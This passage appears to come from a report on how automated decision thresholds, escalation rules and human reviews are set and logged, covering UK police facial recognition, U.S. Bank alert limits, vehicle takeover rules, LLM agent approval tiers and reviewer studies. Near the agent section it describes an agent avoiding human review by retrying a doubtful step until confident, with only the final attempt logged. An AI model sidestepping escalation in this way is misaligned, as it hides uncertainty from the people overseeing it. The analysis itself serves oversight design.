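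Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender biases. The argument for the lower threshold is that a missed match may leave a violent offender free, whereas an officer can discard a false match. Both arguments are about policy, and the public could hardly take part in them without knowing that the threshold had gone up and then back down.

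The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned about the bias more than a year after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said the regulator had heard only the week before. She called this disappointing because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

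### What outsiders can work out about the current setting

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the system now uses. The Home Office has said that at the "operational setting" the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. That rate points to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's table.

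Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the share of people correctly found only from 99.0% to 99.8%, but it raises the share of searches with a false match from 2.7% to 32.6%. The Home Office said that the software is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The differences between groups in false matches were too small to be statistically significant at 0.85, but they were large at every lower threshold in the table. Whether the circumstances are limited therefore depends on the threshold used, which the Home Office has not disclosed.

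More recent figures raise the same problem. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), which cites the police inspectorate. The share before the 2024 order was 56%. Police may have lowered the threshold below its old level, the database may have grown, or the two percentages may count different sets of searches. A dated history of the settings would at least show whether the first explanation is right.

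The secrecy also matters to individuals. If a search in autumn 2024 wrongly returned a woman's custody photo and police then questioned her, she cannot find out whether the higher threshold, which was in force for only about a month, would have kept her off the list. Ministers later asked the inspectorate to examine whether anyone had been wrongfully arrested, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026). To trace the people whom a particular threshold had put at risk of wrongful arrest, an inspector would need a log of each search, including its threshold and the faces it returned.

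### Live facial recognition

Police are more open about the thresholds of *live facial recognition*, which compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist of wanted people. POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, reports that some forces use a threshold of 0.6. At that setting, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, below the 0.1% in the College of Policing's guidance.

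That rate, like the College's, is a share of everyone who passed the cameras. The ten false alerts were about 0.5% of all alerts, which is probably the more useful figure for an officer deciding whether to stop somebody. Readers can calculate it because the counts are public along with the threshold. If the false alert rate later rises, they can also ask whether the force has changed the threshold from 0.6.

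The National Physical Laboratory points out that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable, so a threshold of 0.6 in live systems is not necessarily less strict than one of 0.8.

Public thresholds for live systems make it harder to argue that facial recognition cannot work unless the threshold is secret. They do not prove that the police could safely publish the threshold for the national database, because a suspect might use that information differently. The government continues to write thresholds into its rules for live use. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the October 2026 rules for the Home Office's immigration officers cover accuracy thresholds and watchlist safeguards.

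### The replacement algorithm and the planned law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from IDEMIA for a national face-matching service. In December 2025 it planned to begin operational tests early in 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it expected to have the algorithm in operation that year. The timetable has since slipped, and police forces will be able to roll out the algorithm from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November.

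The same announcement describes the new algorithm as "highly accurate and without bias". The test results look very good, but they apply to specific thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the algorithm found every right person and made no false matches, in any group, at thresholds between 3,052 and 3,981. (IDEMIA's scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's.) The Home Office had earlier said, more carefully, that police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation. If forces get too few leads at a setting in this range, they may again ask for a lower one. Without a record of the setting, outsiders could not tell whether the test results still applied.

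The government also plans a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an independent oversight body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Under the plan, the body could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules, and police technologies would need independent tests for bias.

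An oversight body could use those powers to demand thresholds and the reasons for them, but the details are undecided. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked, among other things, how national technical and operational standards would emerge and who would judge whether a particular use is effective and acceptable. The answers will affect whether police chiefs could again raise and lower a national threshold within a few weeks without telling a regulator.

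### U.S. Bank and the cases below the threshold

A false match at least brings a case to someone's attention. A threshold can also hide errors, as it did at U.S. Bank, one of the largest banks in the United States.

American banks have to watch for money laundering and file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Software raises alerts about unusual transactions, and staff investigate the alerts and decide which ones to report. U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts according to how many people it had to review them, so the size of its compliance department partly determined which transactions a person looked at.

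The bank could check what it was missing with *below-threshold testing*, in which staff review a sample of transactions that fell just short of an alert as if the software had flagged them. The threshold is too high if many of them turn out to be suspicious, and probably low enough if hardly any do.

Suppose that 2,000 transactions a month fall just below a bank's threshold and staff review a random 100 of them. If two lead to reports, the bank can reasonably argue that reviewing 100 transactions to find two is a poor use of staff time. If 50 do, the bank misses an estimated 1,000 reportable transactions a month in that range, though with a sample of this size the true figure is probably between 800 and 1,200. The estimate applies only to the range that staff sampled, so the bank would have to sample lower ranges to find where suspicious transactions become rare.

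At U.S. Bank, on average half of the transactions that staff reviewed in these tests led to suspicious activity reports. The bank stopped the testing in 2012 instead of raising its alert limits and hiring more investigators. In February 2018, FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty on the bank for its alert limits and other failures.

An organisation may have good reasons to let capacity influence a threshold. A hospital with ten free beds, for example, has to. But a bank can hire people more easily than a hospital can add intensive care beds, and it must report suspicious transactions regardless of how many staff it employs. If a specification had given "staffing" as the reason for the alert limits, an examiner could have seen the problem in a few minutes. A list of alerts and the decisions on them would not have revealed it, because the investigators could have handled every alert correctly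 while half of the sampled transactions just below the limit deserved a report.

The test results were important evidence because they showed that the limits had consequences the bank could have known about. Using test results as evidence in this way also gives other organisations an incentive not to test unless a regulator requires it.

British police wanted more results from their system and U.S. Bank wanted fewer, but judging either threshold meant looking at the cases that a different one would have treated differently. This is possible only if the organisation keeps some record of cases it did not flag, which can be difficult. According to POST, live facial recognition automatically deletes the images of people who do not match the watchlist. This protects the privacy of millions of passers-by, but police cannot go back and check how many wanted people scored just under 0.6. They would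 have to estimate the number another way, for example by putting volunteers on a test watchlist and having them walk past the camera.

### When a trained person checks every match

A serious counterargument from the police and the Home Office is that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator looks at every possible match from the Police National Database, an investigating officer then reviews it, and police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. On this view, the threshold only determines how many photos the operator has to look at, and setting it low is sensible because the operator can discard false matches but would never see a correct match left off the list.

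This last point is a good reason for a low threshold, but it also makes the threshold more important to record, because the lower it is, the more the outcome depends on the reviewers. Suppose that reviewers wrongly accept 1 in 100 of the searches with false matches. At the laboratory's rates, 100,000 searches for people who are not in the database would include 2,700 with false matches at a threshold of 0.80, and reviewers would accept 27 of them. At 0.70, there would be 32,600, and equally careful reviewers would accept 326, twelve times as many.

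The real increase may be smaller, because the extra faces at a lower threshold look less like the person in the submitted photo and may be easier to reject. It could also be larger if reviewers get tired or start to trust the list. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results do not show how the operators' checks would affect the increase.

A check that works equally well for everyone does not remove the bias either. If reviewers still accept 1 in 100 false matches, then at a threshold of 0.80 they would accept 99 per 100,000 such searches for Black women and 1 for white women. To equalise the results, they would have to be much better at spotting false matches of Black women. The Home Office says that the police have reissued training and guidance to keep the bias from influencing investigations. This may help, but it does not measure whether reviewers correct the bias.

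There is some evidence that the checks stop many false matches. Forces ran more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024, and as of November 2025 they had reported no wrongful arrests from such searches, according to police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. This evidence is weak because a force may not recognise or report such an arrest, and nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. POST has since linked retrospective facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

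The best evidence so far comes from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS. The Home Office had asked it to make sure that safeguards against bias were "consistent and robust", according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises the inspectors' November 2026 report. Some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it, and some did not always look for enough other evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had submitted blurred photos and photos with several faces, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

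These findings contradict the claim that the threshold hardly matters because people check the matches. The checks may still be useful, since "a small number of cases" suggests that officers usually do better. But the true number could be higher. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch says police are not logging their use of the technology. If she is right, inspectors may have had no way to find some of the cases.

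A false match can harm a person even when a human check eventually catches it. Live facial recognition cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner from London. The human check worked in the sense that police did not arrest him, but he says they detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

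## How escalation rules send cases to people, and how this is recorded

British police send every possible match from the national database to a trained operator. Most organisations that score large numbers of cases cannot do that, so they write escalation rules to pick out the cases a person will see. A complete rule has six parts. The table shows these parts for the rule that applied to Anna (some details are invented), next to the entries the lender's system should have made about her case.

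| Part | What the rule states in advance | What the log holds for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Score of at least 0.10 and below 0.20 | Score 0.11, both thresholds, version of the rule, 12 March 09:14 |
| Recipient | Any underwriter for personal loans | Arrival in the queue at 09:14, name of the underwriter who took the case |
| Information passed on | Application, payslips, score, proposed outcome | List of the documents he could open, and the proposal to approve |
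| Time limit | Two working days | Opened 13 March 10:05, decided 10:21 |
| Next level | Senior underwriter, two more working days | Not reached |
| Default if nobody acts | Refuse | Not used |

The log should include the last two entries, even though they look pointless. If it doesn't mention the default, a reader cannot tell whether the time never ran out or the system does not log time limits.

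The information passed on determines what a reviewer can find. The underwriter noticed the problem with Anna's income because he had her payslips. If he had received only the score and the proposal, he would have had little reason to disagree, and a reader of the log could not tell why unless it listed the documents he received.

### What sets off an escalation

A score in the review band is the most familiar trigger, but it catches only cases the model places near a threshold. A model can give a confident score to a case unlike anything in its training data. An applicant who has just moved from abroad might score 0.04 because the model treats a missing credit history as an absence of debts. A trigger for unfamiliar input, such as an empty field or an unusual value, would send her case to a person whatever her score.

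Other triggers depend on what is at stake. A lender may want an underwriter to see every loan above €50,000, and a company may require a person to approve any payment it could not recover, even if the system's confidence is very high.

An organisation can also send a random sample of automatic decisions to reviewers, to find out how often the system is wrong in cases that no other rule escalates. A complaint can trigger a review after the decision, but only if the affected person knows about the decision and where to complain. The case should go to someone other than the original reviewer.

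Several triggers can apply to the same case, and the log should list them all. Suppose a €60,000 application scores 0.15, and the log lists only "large loan" as the reason for review. The lender would overestimate how much work dropping the large-loan rule would save, because the application's score would send it to an underwriter anyway.

### How wide the review band should be

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should leave a character unclassified. Researchers call this the *reject option*. It adds a third choice to the cost calculation for a single threshold.

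At a default probability of p, approving still costs p × C_FN on average and refusing (1 − p) × C_FP, while a review costs r in staff time and delay. If reviewers never make mistakes, a review is cheaper than approving when r < p × C_FN, and cheaper than refusing when r < (1 − p) × C_FP. Both conditions hold when

r / C_FN < p < 1 − r / C_FP.

With costs of 5 for a wrongful approval, 1 for a wrongful refusal and 0.3 for a review, the band of scores sent to review runs from 0.06 to 0.70. At Anna's score of 0.11, approving would cost 0.55 on average, refusing 0.89 and a review 0.30. The band narrows as reviews become more expensive and disappears when a review costs about 0.83. At that point its two edges meet at 0.167, the threshold for a lender with no reviewers.

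The formula can also be used to infer costs from a review band. A band from 0.10 to 0.20 implies that a default costs eight times as much as a wrongful refusal, and a review 0.8 times as much as a wrongful refusal. The lender raised the lower edge to 0.12 because the review queue was long. A long queue was a reason to put a higher cost on reviews, but that would have moved both edges inwards. Moving only the lower edge implies that a default now costs 6.7 times as much as a wrongful refusal instead of eight times, a change that probably nobody at the lender intended.

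Real reviewers make mistakes, and the cost of a review has to include them. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of the good applicants they see and wrongly approve 20% of those who would default. With the costs of 5, 1 and 0.3, a review now costs

0.3 + 0.2 × 5p + 0.1 × (1 − p),

and the band shrinks to between about 0.10 and 0.32. If reviewers approved 60% of the applicants who would default, no score would justify a review. The same is true of a reviewer who always accepts the system's proposal, because the review then costs 0.3 and changes nothing.

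This calculation assumes that reviewers are equally good at every kind of case, which is unlikely. *Learning to defer* avoids that assumption by training a model to recognise the cases that a person would decide better. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in *Predict Responsibly* (2018) that the model should account for the accuracy and biases of the person who receives the case. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 how to train the model and its deferral rule together so that, with enough data, the division of work between model and person approaches the best possible.

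When a deferral model trained on reviewers' past decisions chooses which cases to escalate, it may escalate only one of two applicants with the same score, because underwriters are good at judging one kind of income and bad at judging another. This may well lead to better decisions, but it makes the trigger harder to record. The specification has to identify the model's version and the reviewers it learned from, rather than just a score band, and the log has to keep the model's output for every case. When those reviewers leave, the model may send their successors the wrong cases.

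### When reviewers cannot keep up

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and its rules refer 8% of them to human reviewers. At six minutes each, those 800 cases need 80 hours of reviewers' time. If the organisation has 56 reviewer hours available each day, its reviewers finish 560 cases and the backlog grows by 240 cases a day.

After five days the backlog is 1,200 cases, more than two days' work. If the rule allows two days for a review and reviewers take the oldest cases first, cases begin to miss the deadline on the seventh day. From then on, about 240 cases a day, or 30% of all escalated cases, receive the default decision.

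If nobody wrote down a default for cases still waiting for review, whoever programmed the queue chose one, perhaps without noticing. A payment system, for example, might release the money after a while or hold it indefinitely. Reviewers may also clear the backlog by working faster. Finishing 800 cases in 56 hours would leave them 4.2 minutes for each, and a log that recorded only their decisions would show that a person had reviewed every case but not how long each review took.

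The organisation can hire more reviewers, narrow the band until only 5.6% of cases fall inside it (much as U.S. Bank limited its alerts), or accept that many cases will be decided by default. It should record its choice in the specification, along with the expected number of referrals and the minutes allowed for each. A daily count of cases referred, reviewed and decided by default would show the shortfall on the first day.

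The best automatic outcome when time for review runs out depends on which error is worse and whether anyone can undo it. A lender that refuses may lose a good customer, but it avoids lending €15,000 to someone nobody has checked. However, if a bad loan costs five times as much as refusing a good customer, refusal has the lower expected cost only when the estimated risk of non-repayment is above 0.167. A lender that refuses everyone whose time runs out is therefore too strict with applicants in the lower part of its review band.

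A default can also change the legal status of a decision. If Anna's application had run out of time, no person would have decided it. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the lender probably could not have claimed meaningful human involvement, even though its log would have shown that the case went to two underwriters.

### Rules that should have fired and did not

A log of escalations does not show cases that a rule should have escalated but didn't. If a software fault had let the system approve Anna automatically, her case would have looked like any other approval until somebody compared her score with the band.

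To make such failures visible, the system has to log every rule check, including those that did not lead to an escalation, with the values used and the result. The organisation can then reapply the written rules to the day's cases and compare the results with the log. If 812 cases had scores in the band but the log contains only 800 escalations, 12 people missed a review that the rules entitled them to.

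The random sample helps find cases that the rules should have covered but did not, which this comparison cannot do. The system in the example decides 9,200 cases a day without a person. A 1% sample is 92 cases, which take a little over nine hours to review. If reviewers find three mistakes, the system probably makes about 300 a day, although the sample is so small that the true figure could be from about 60 to 850. An organisation that is already 24 hours short will be tempted to drop the sample first, since most of those reviews find no mistakes.

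### A car that asks its driver to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out both an escalation rule for vehicles and how escalations are recorded. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The original version, which entered into force in January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty register, limited the speed to 60 km/h.

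When the system reaches a situation it cannot handle, it must issue a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over. The trigger may be a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as roadworks or bad weather, or a fault in the system. The driver can also trigger a demand by unbuckling the seat belt or leaving the seat for more than a second.

The rule includes a check that the recipient can respond, which is unusual. The car monitors signs such as blinking and head movements, and treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these signs have indicated availability in the last 30 seconds. If the driver is deemed unavailable, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

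Once a demand starts, the car switches off any entertainment on its own displays and shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel. Within four seconds it must step up the warning and, if it is moving, add one the driver can feel. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, in which it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on. The manoeuvre may not begin until at least ten seconds after the demand starts, unless there is a severe fault.

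For planned events, the United Nations rules set the time limit by working backwards from the default. The car must issue the demand early enough that, if the driver ignores it, the car will stop before reaching the exit. A lender with a legal deadline for answering applicants could set its review limits in the same way.

The driver cannot activate the system unless its data recorder is working, and if the recorder fails on the road, the car must prompt the driver to take over. Under the same rule, Anna's lender would have to stop deciding loans automatically whenever its log was not working.

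The recorder logs every transition demand, with one of eight reasons, and every deactivation, emergency manoeuvre, minimum risk manoeuvre and detected collision. Each entry has a date and a time to the nearest second, and a reader must be able to identify the software version in use at that moment. If the recorder shows a transition demand at 14:02:10 and a deactivation by steering at 14:02:17, the driver took over after about seven seconds. If the next entry is instead a minimum risk manoeuvre at 14:02:21, the driver did not respond in time.

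Manufacturers may record more, but the required minimum leaves gaps. Roadworks, a snowstorm and a load fallen from a lorry all come under the same entry, "unplanned event". The required entries do not include the stronger warning due within four seconds, so the record may not show whether the driver received it. A driver can also take over by holding the wheel and watching the road, but the listed reasons for deactivation do not include this. Each recorded time may be wrong by up to a second, so the record may not show whether a driver had nine seconds or ten.

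Some of these gaps may reflect the recorder's purpose. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the responsible UN working party agreed that the recorder exists mainly to monitor safety and to identify when the system was in control. Others may use the data to establish liability, but the working party did not design the requirements for that. Even so, in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, the British transport research company TRL expects the data to help determine who was responsible for driving at the time of an incident.

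The UN adopted broader rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel global technical regulation. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules distinguish systems that need a person ready to take over from systems that do not. If that person fails to respond, the vehicle still has to bring itself to a safe state. Without such a person, the escalation rule has only a trigger and a default, and the record has to show whether the vehicle chose a safe default in time.

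GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises the UN's guidance on what recorders in automated vehicles should store. They should log activations, fallback responses and each time a vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. They should also keep continuous data on the vehicle's movements and sensors around events such as collisions. The drafters later moved the guidance into an annex of the new regulation. A May 2026 proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would have the global technical regulation require images from seven seconds before such an event to seven seconds after it.

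Images could help an investigator work out whether a system should have issued a transition demand when it did not. If a car hits a barrier at roadworks and the older recorder shows no demand, the investigator knows only that the system issued none. An image from five seconds earlier might show that the roadworks were plainly visible. Lane keeping systems may not get this improvement soon. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Sweden asked before the vote whether the UN planned to align the recording rules in Regulation No. 157 with the new ones.

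### Approval tiers for AI agents

Software agents built on language models can send emails, move money and delete files, so an organisation must decide which of these actions need a person's approval first. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers for agents that work with the security teams of financial institutions.

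| Tier | Actions | Evidence needed before the agent proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible lookups, sorting and summaries | None |
| 2 | Medium-impact actions, reversible containment of a threat, draft notices to regulators | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Actions that are severe, hard to reverse, legally binding or affect customers | Approval by a named person, with a recorded justification |

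This requires part of the record to exist before an agent takes a Tier 3 action, because a named person must first approve the action and give a reason. The underwriter, by contrast, could have refused Anna's loan and filled in his reason a week later or not at all.

In the paper's example, an agent finds an email that appears to impersonate a client and asks for a transfer of €184,000. The agent rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71. It proposes to hold the payment and draft an incident report for the regulator. This puts the case in Tier 2, so the agent must wait for an analyst to countersign. The record refers to the email, the security alert, a profile of the client's usual language and the searches the agent ran.

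The choice of tier is debatable. The bank can release a held payment, but if the email was genuine, the client may already have missed a deadline, and actions that affect customers belong in Tier 3. The system logs its reasons for choosing a tier, so an auditor can examine them later, but the main agent makes the choice and therefore determines how closely people supervise it.

Fatouros and colleagues plan to test this by comparing the agent's choices with the correct tiers for a set of scenarios. The agent has to score at least 0.9 on a common accuracy measure, where 1 is perfect. They have not yet run the test. The measure also doesn't account for how harmful each mistake is, even though putting a Tier 3 action in Tier 1 skips a necessary approval and the opposite mistake only wastes someone's time.

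The tiers also set no time limit for answering an agent's request and no default if nobody answers. The obvious default is to do nothing, which is safe if the request is to delete a file but may let a suspicious payment go through if the request is to hold it.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, write escalation rules as code that runs alongside the agent. A *hard* rule blocks an action or sends it to a person, for example when a payment exceeds a fixed limit. A *soft* rule only raises a warning, for example about trading in a volatile stock, and the system can consider the warning and the context before deciding whether to escalate. Their table of example rules forbids the agent from reading files that contain passwords or keys, but their sample code lets it read such files if a person approves. An auditor who saw only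 the table would expect the agent never to read these files, which is a good reason to keep the code that ran as well as the policy.

They also print a log from an illustrative agent that writes emails to customers. The person who started the task has to approve an email once the agent has written it. The log records who must approve, what they have to do, when the rule applies and how the request reaches them. It then records the reply, which was to change the date of an event to 31 October. These settings also contain no time limit and no default.

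In this example, a language model decides whether the condition for approval has occurred. The log records the model's answer and its reason, which cites an earlier entry showing that the email existed at 08:24:37. Anyone can recheck a numeric trigger, such as whether 0.11 lies between 0.10 and 0.20, but a language model may give a different answer if asked again, so an auditor would have trouble checking this trigger without the recorded answer and reason.

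An agent can also avoid a review without breaking any rule. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes six possible responses to the system's level of confidence, including escalating to a person and trying again. An agent that repeats a doubtful step until its confidence is high enough may never escalate to a person. If the log keeps only the last attempt, a reviewer will see the confident result but not the doubtful ones before it.

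## How reviewers' actions are recorded and what the records show

The underwriter opened Anna's file at 10:05 on 13 March and refused her loan at 10:21, when the escalation log ends. A *review entry* records what he did in those sixteen minutes.

### The fields of a review entry

The table shows what the lender's entry for Anna should hold (some details are invented) and how each field can mislead.

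| Field | Entry for Anna's review | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Underwriter 27, personal loans | Colleagues may share a login |
| Authority | May approve or refuse loans up to €25,000 | A manager may reverse every override, whatever the policy allows |
| What was on the screen | Application, payslips, score of 0.11, proposal to approve | Lists what he could read, not what he read |
| Own view before seeing the output | None; the proposal appeared when he opened the file | He could type in anything to get to the proposal |
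| Decision | Refuse (override) | A careless confirmation looks the same as a careful one |
| Reason | Code 4, "income discrepancy", with a note | Reviewers may choose codes by habit |
| Time spent | 10:05 to 10:21 | The file may have been open while he was on the phone |

Recorded times are more useful for ruling out a review than for confirming one. If the underwriter had refused the loan four seconds after opening the file, he could hardly have compared the payslips with the application. He took sixteen minutes, which is long enough to compare them, but the entry doesn't show that he did.

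Reason codes are quick to enter and easy to count, but a busy reviewer may pick the same one every time. The lender can test for this by changing the order of the menu for half its reviewers. If "income discrepancy" accounts for 60% of overrides when it is at the top of the menu and 25% when it is at the bottom, many of the codes don't record the reviewer's actual reason. A note such as "January payslip shows €2,100, application says €2,900" is better evidence because someone else can check it against the payslip. If the lender requires a reason only for overrides, agreeing with the system becomes the quickest way to finish a case.

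The reviewer's own view is the most informative field about automation bias, but collecting it takes an extra step. The software has to hide the score and the proposal until the reviewer has entered a provisional decision. Suppose one underwriter's provisional decisions differ from the proposal in 100 of 1,000 cases, and she switches to the proposal in 90 of them. A colleague's differ in ten, and the colleague never switches. Both have ten overrides, so only the provisional decisions show how often the first underwriter changed her mind after seeing the proposal. That may not be a fault, since the system could have been right in most of those 90 cases.

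### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest statistic to calculate from review entries is the *override rate*, the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the system's output. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 cases, and the system is wrong in 50 of them. The first reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the 950 correct outputs, which makes about 40 overrides. The second overrides 40 cases at random, so both have an override rate of about 4%.

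| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | Nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | About 40 | 40 | 0 |
| System errors corrected | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 9.5 | 38 | 0 |
| Wrong outcomes at the end | 29.5 | 86 | 50 |

The careful reviewer and the random reviewer both have an override rate of about 4%. The careful one removes two fifths of the wrong outcomes, but the random one increases their number.

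Changes in the override rate are just as hard to interpret. If a better model makes only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, the careful reviewer corrects 6 of them and wrongly overturns about 10 correct outputs. The rate falls from 4% to 1.6%, although the reviewer is as careful as before. A manager who saw only the two rates might suspect the reviewer had stopped paying attention.

The override rate sets an upper limit on the share of the system's errors that a reviewer can have corrected. If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer overrides five cases, the reviewer can have corrected at most five errors, or 10%. To calculate this limit, the organisation needs an estimate of how often the system is wrong, which it can't get from the overrides.

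### Better tests of a reviewer

In a *planted-error test*, the organisation gives reviewers some cases where it knows the system's proposal is wrong and counts how many they catch. The guide to human oversight from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends that systems include a "forced error mode" for this purpose.

In an experiment of this kind, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). In the main set of 40 mammograms, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the radiologists may have been less careful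 than at work. Still, the gap was very large even for very experienced radiologists, though smaller than for inexperienced ones.

A planted-error test needs many cases to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. The test must also include correct proposals, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Each planted case needs a label hidden from the reviewer so that the organisation can stop the case before a real person gets a refusal letter. Even a well-run test covers only the kinds of mistake its designers thought to include.

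In a *blind second review*, another person decides the same case without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. Suppose a lender's ordinary reviewers refuse 4% of the applicants whom the system proposes to approve, and blind reviewers refuse 12% of the same applicants. Seeing the proposal then seems to prevent about 8 refusals in every 100 of these cases. Those refusals might have been wrong, because the blind reviewers may be too strict. Two people also often disagree even when neither sees the system's output, so the lender should send some cases to two blind reviewers to measure how often this happens.

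The organisation can also follow up overridden cases, but usually in only one direction. If a lender lets reviewers approve applicants whom the system proposed to refuse, it later learns who repaid. If 100 such applicants had an average score of 0.25 and only 8 defaulted, the reviewers probably noticed something the model missed. Anna's override went the other way, so the lender can check it only by having someone else look at the file.

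### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Some of the best evidence on reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone phones to report suspected abuse or neglect, the tool scores the referral from 1 to 20, and a call worker decides whether to *screen in* the family, which means sending someone to investigate.

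For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, which accidentally tested whether workers would catch errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), researchers compared the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where a supervisor had to approve the override. They were particularly good at spotting referrals with scores that were too low, and screened these in more often.

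Later outcomes for the families suggest that the workers had good reason. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to open a case and provide services. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the agency accepted for services more than half of the screened-in referrals whose displayed score was 11 to 15 but should have been higher. They could do this analysis only because they had both the displayed and the correct scores. It would have been impossible if the county had corrected its database and deleted the scores that workers saw.

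The study also compared investigations before and after the agency began using the tool. The share of investigated referrals that led to a new case rose from 18% to 21%, and the share involving a family that already had one rose from 19% to 23%. The share that led to neither fell from 63% to 56%, so the agency apparently got better at choosing whom to investigate. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of scores because other things may have changed at the same time. The agency's own staff also decided who received services, and the figures exclude families it screened out.

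For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analysed four years of the county's screening decisions and interviewed call workers. If the tool had decided alone, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. In the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises the result as workers reducing the tool's bias by overriding erroneous decisions. The workers themselves said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for things the tool could not take into account.

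The 20-point figure may depend on how the researchers converted the tool's scores into the decisions it would have produced alone. A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions were more accurate, and the findings on accuracy were less clear. After publication, the county sent the researchers an updated dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) repeats the analysis with the updated data, and the main findings held.

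A more recent field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), seems at first to contradict them. It compared child-protection decisions made with and without access to an algorithmic risk score. Among children with low scores, access to the score reduced the racial gap in investigations. The paper suggests that workers may fall back on stereotypes when they have no outside benchmark, and that a low score prompted them to compare a Black child with other low-risk children.

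Workers seem to have corrected the tool in Allegheny, where the study compared workers using a tool with the tool alone. *Better Together?* compared workers using a tool with workers alone, and in that experiment the tool seems to have corrected the workers. Both findings can be true because the comparisons are different. People and software may make different mistakes, so that using both treats families more equally than using either alone. However, the experiment found the effect only among low-scoring children, and the paper calls for future work to test whether it appears where families, workers' beliefs and training are different.

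An organisation's override records show where a reviewer departed from the tool, but not what the same reviewer would have decided without it. To find that out, the organisation has to withhold the tool in some cases, or at least ask reviewers for a provisional decision before they see its output.

### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. In his view, this leads to a second flaw. If everyone assumes that a reviewer will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a bad algorithm, face less scrutiny because a person is nominally in charge, and avoid responsibility for the harm.

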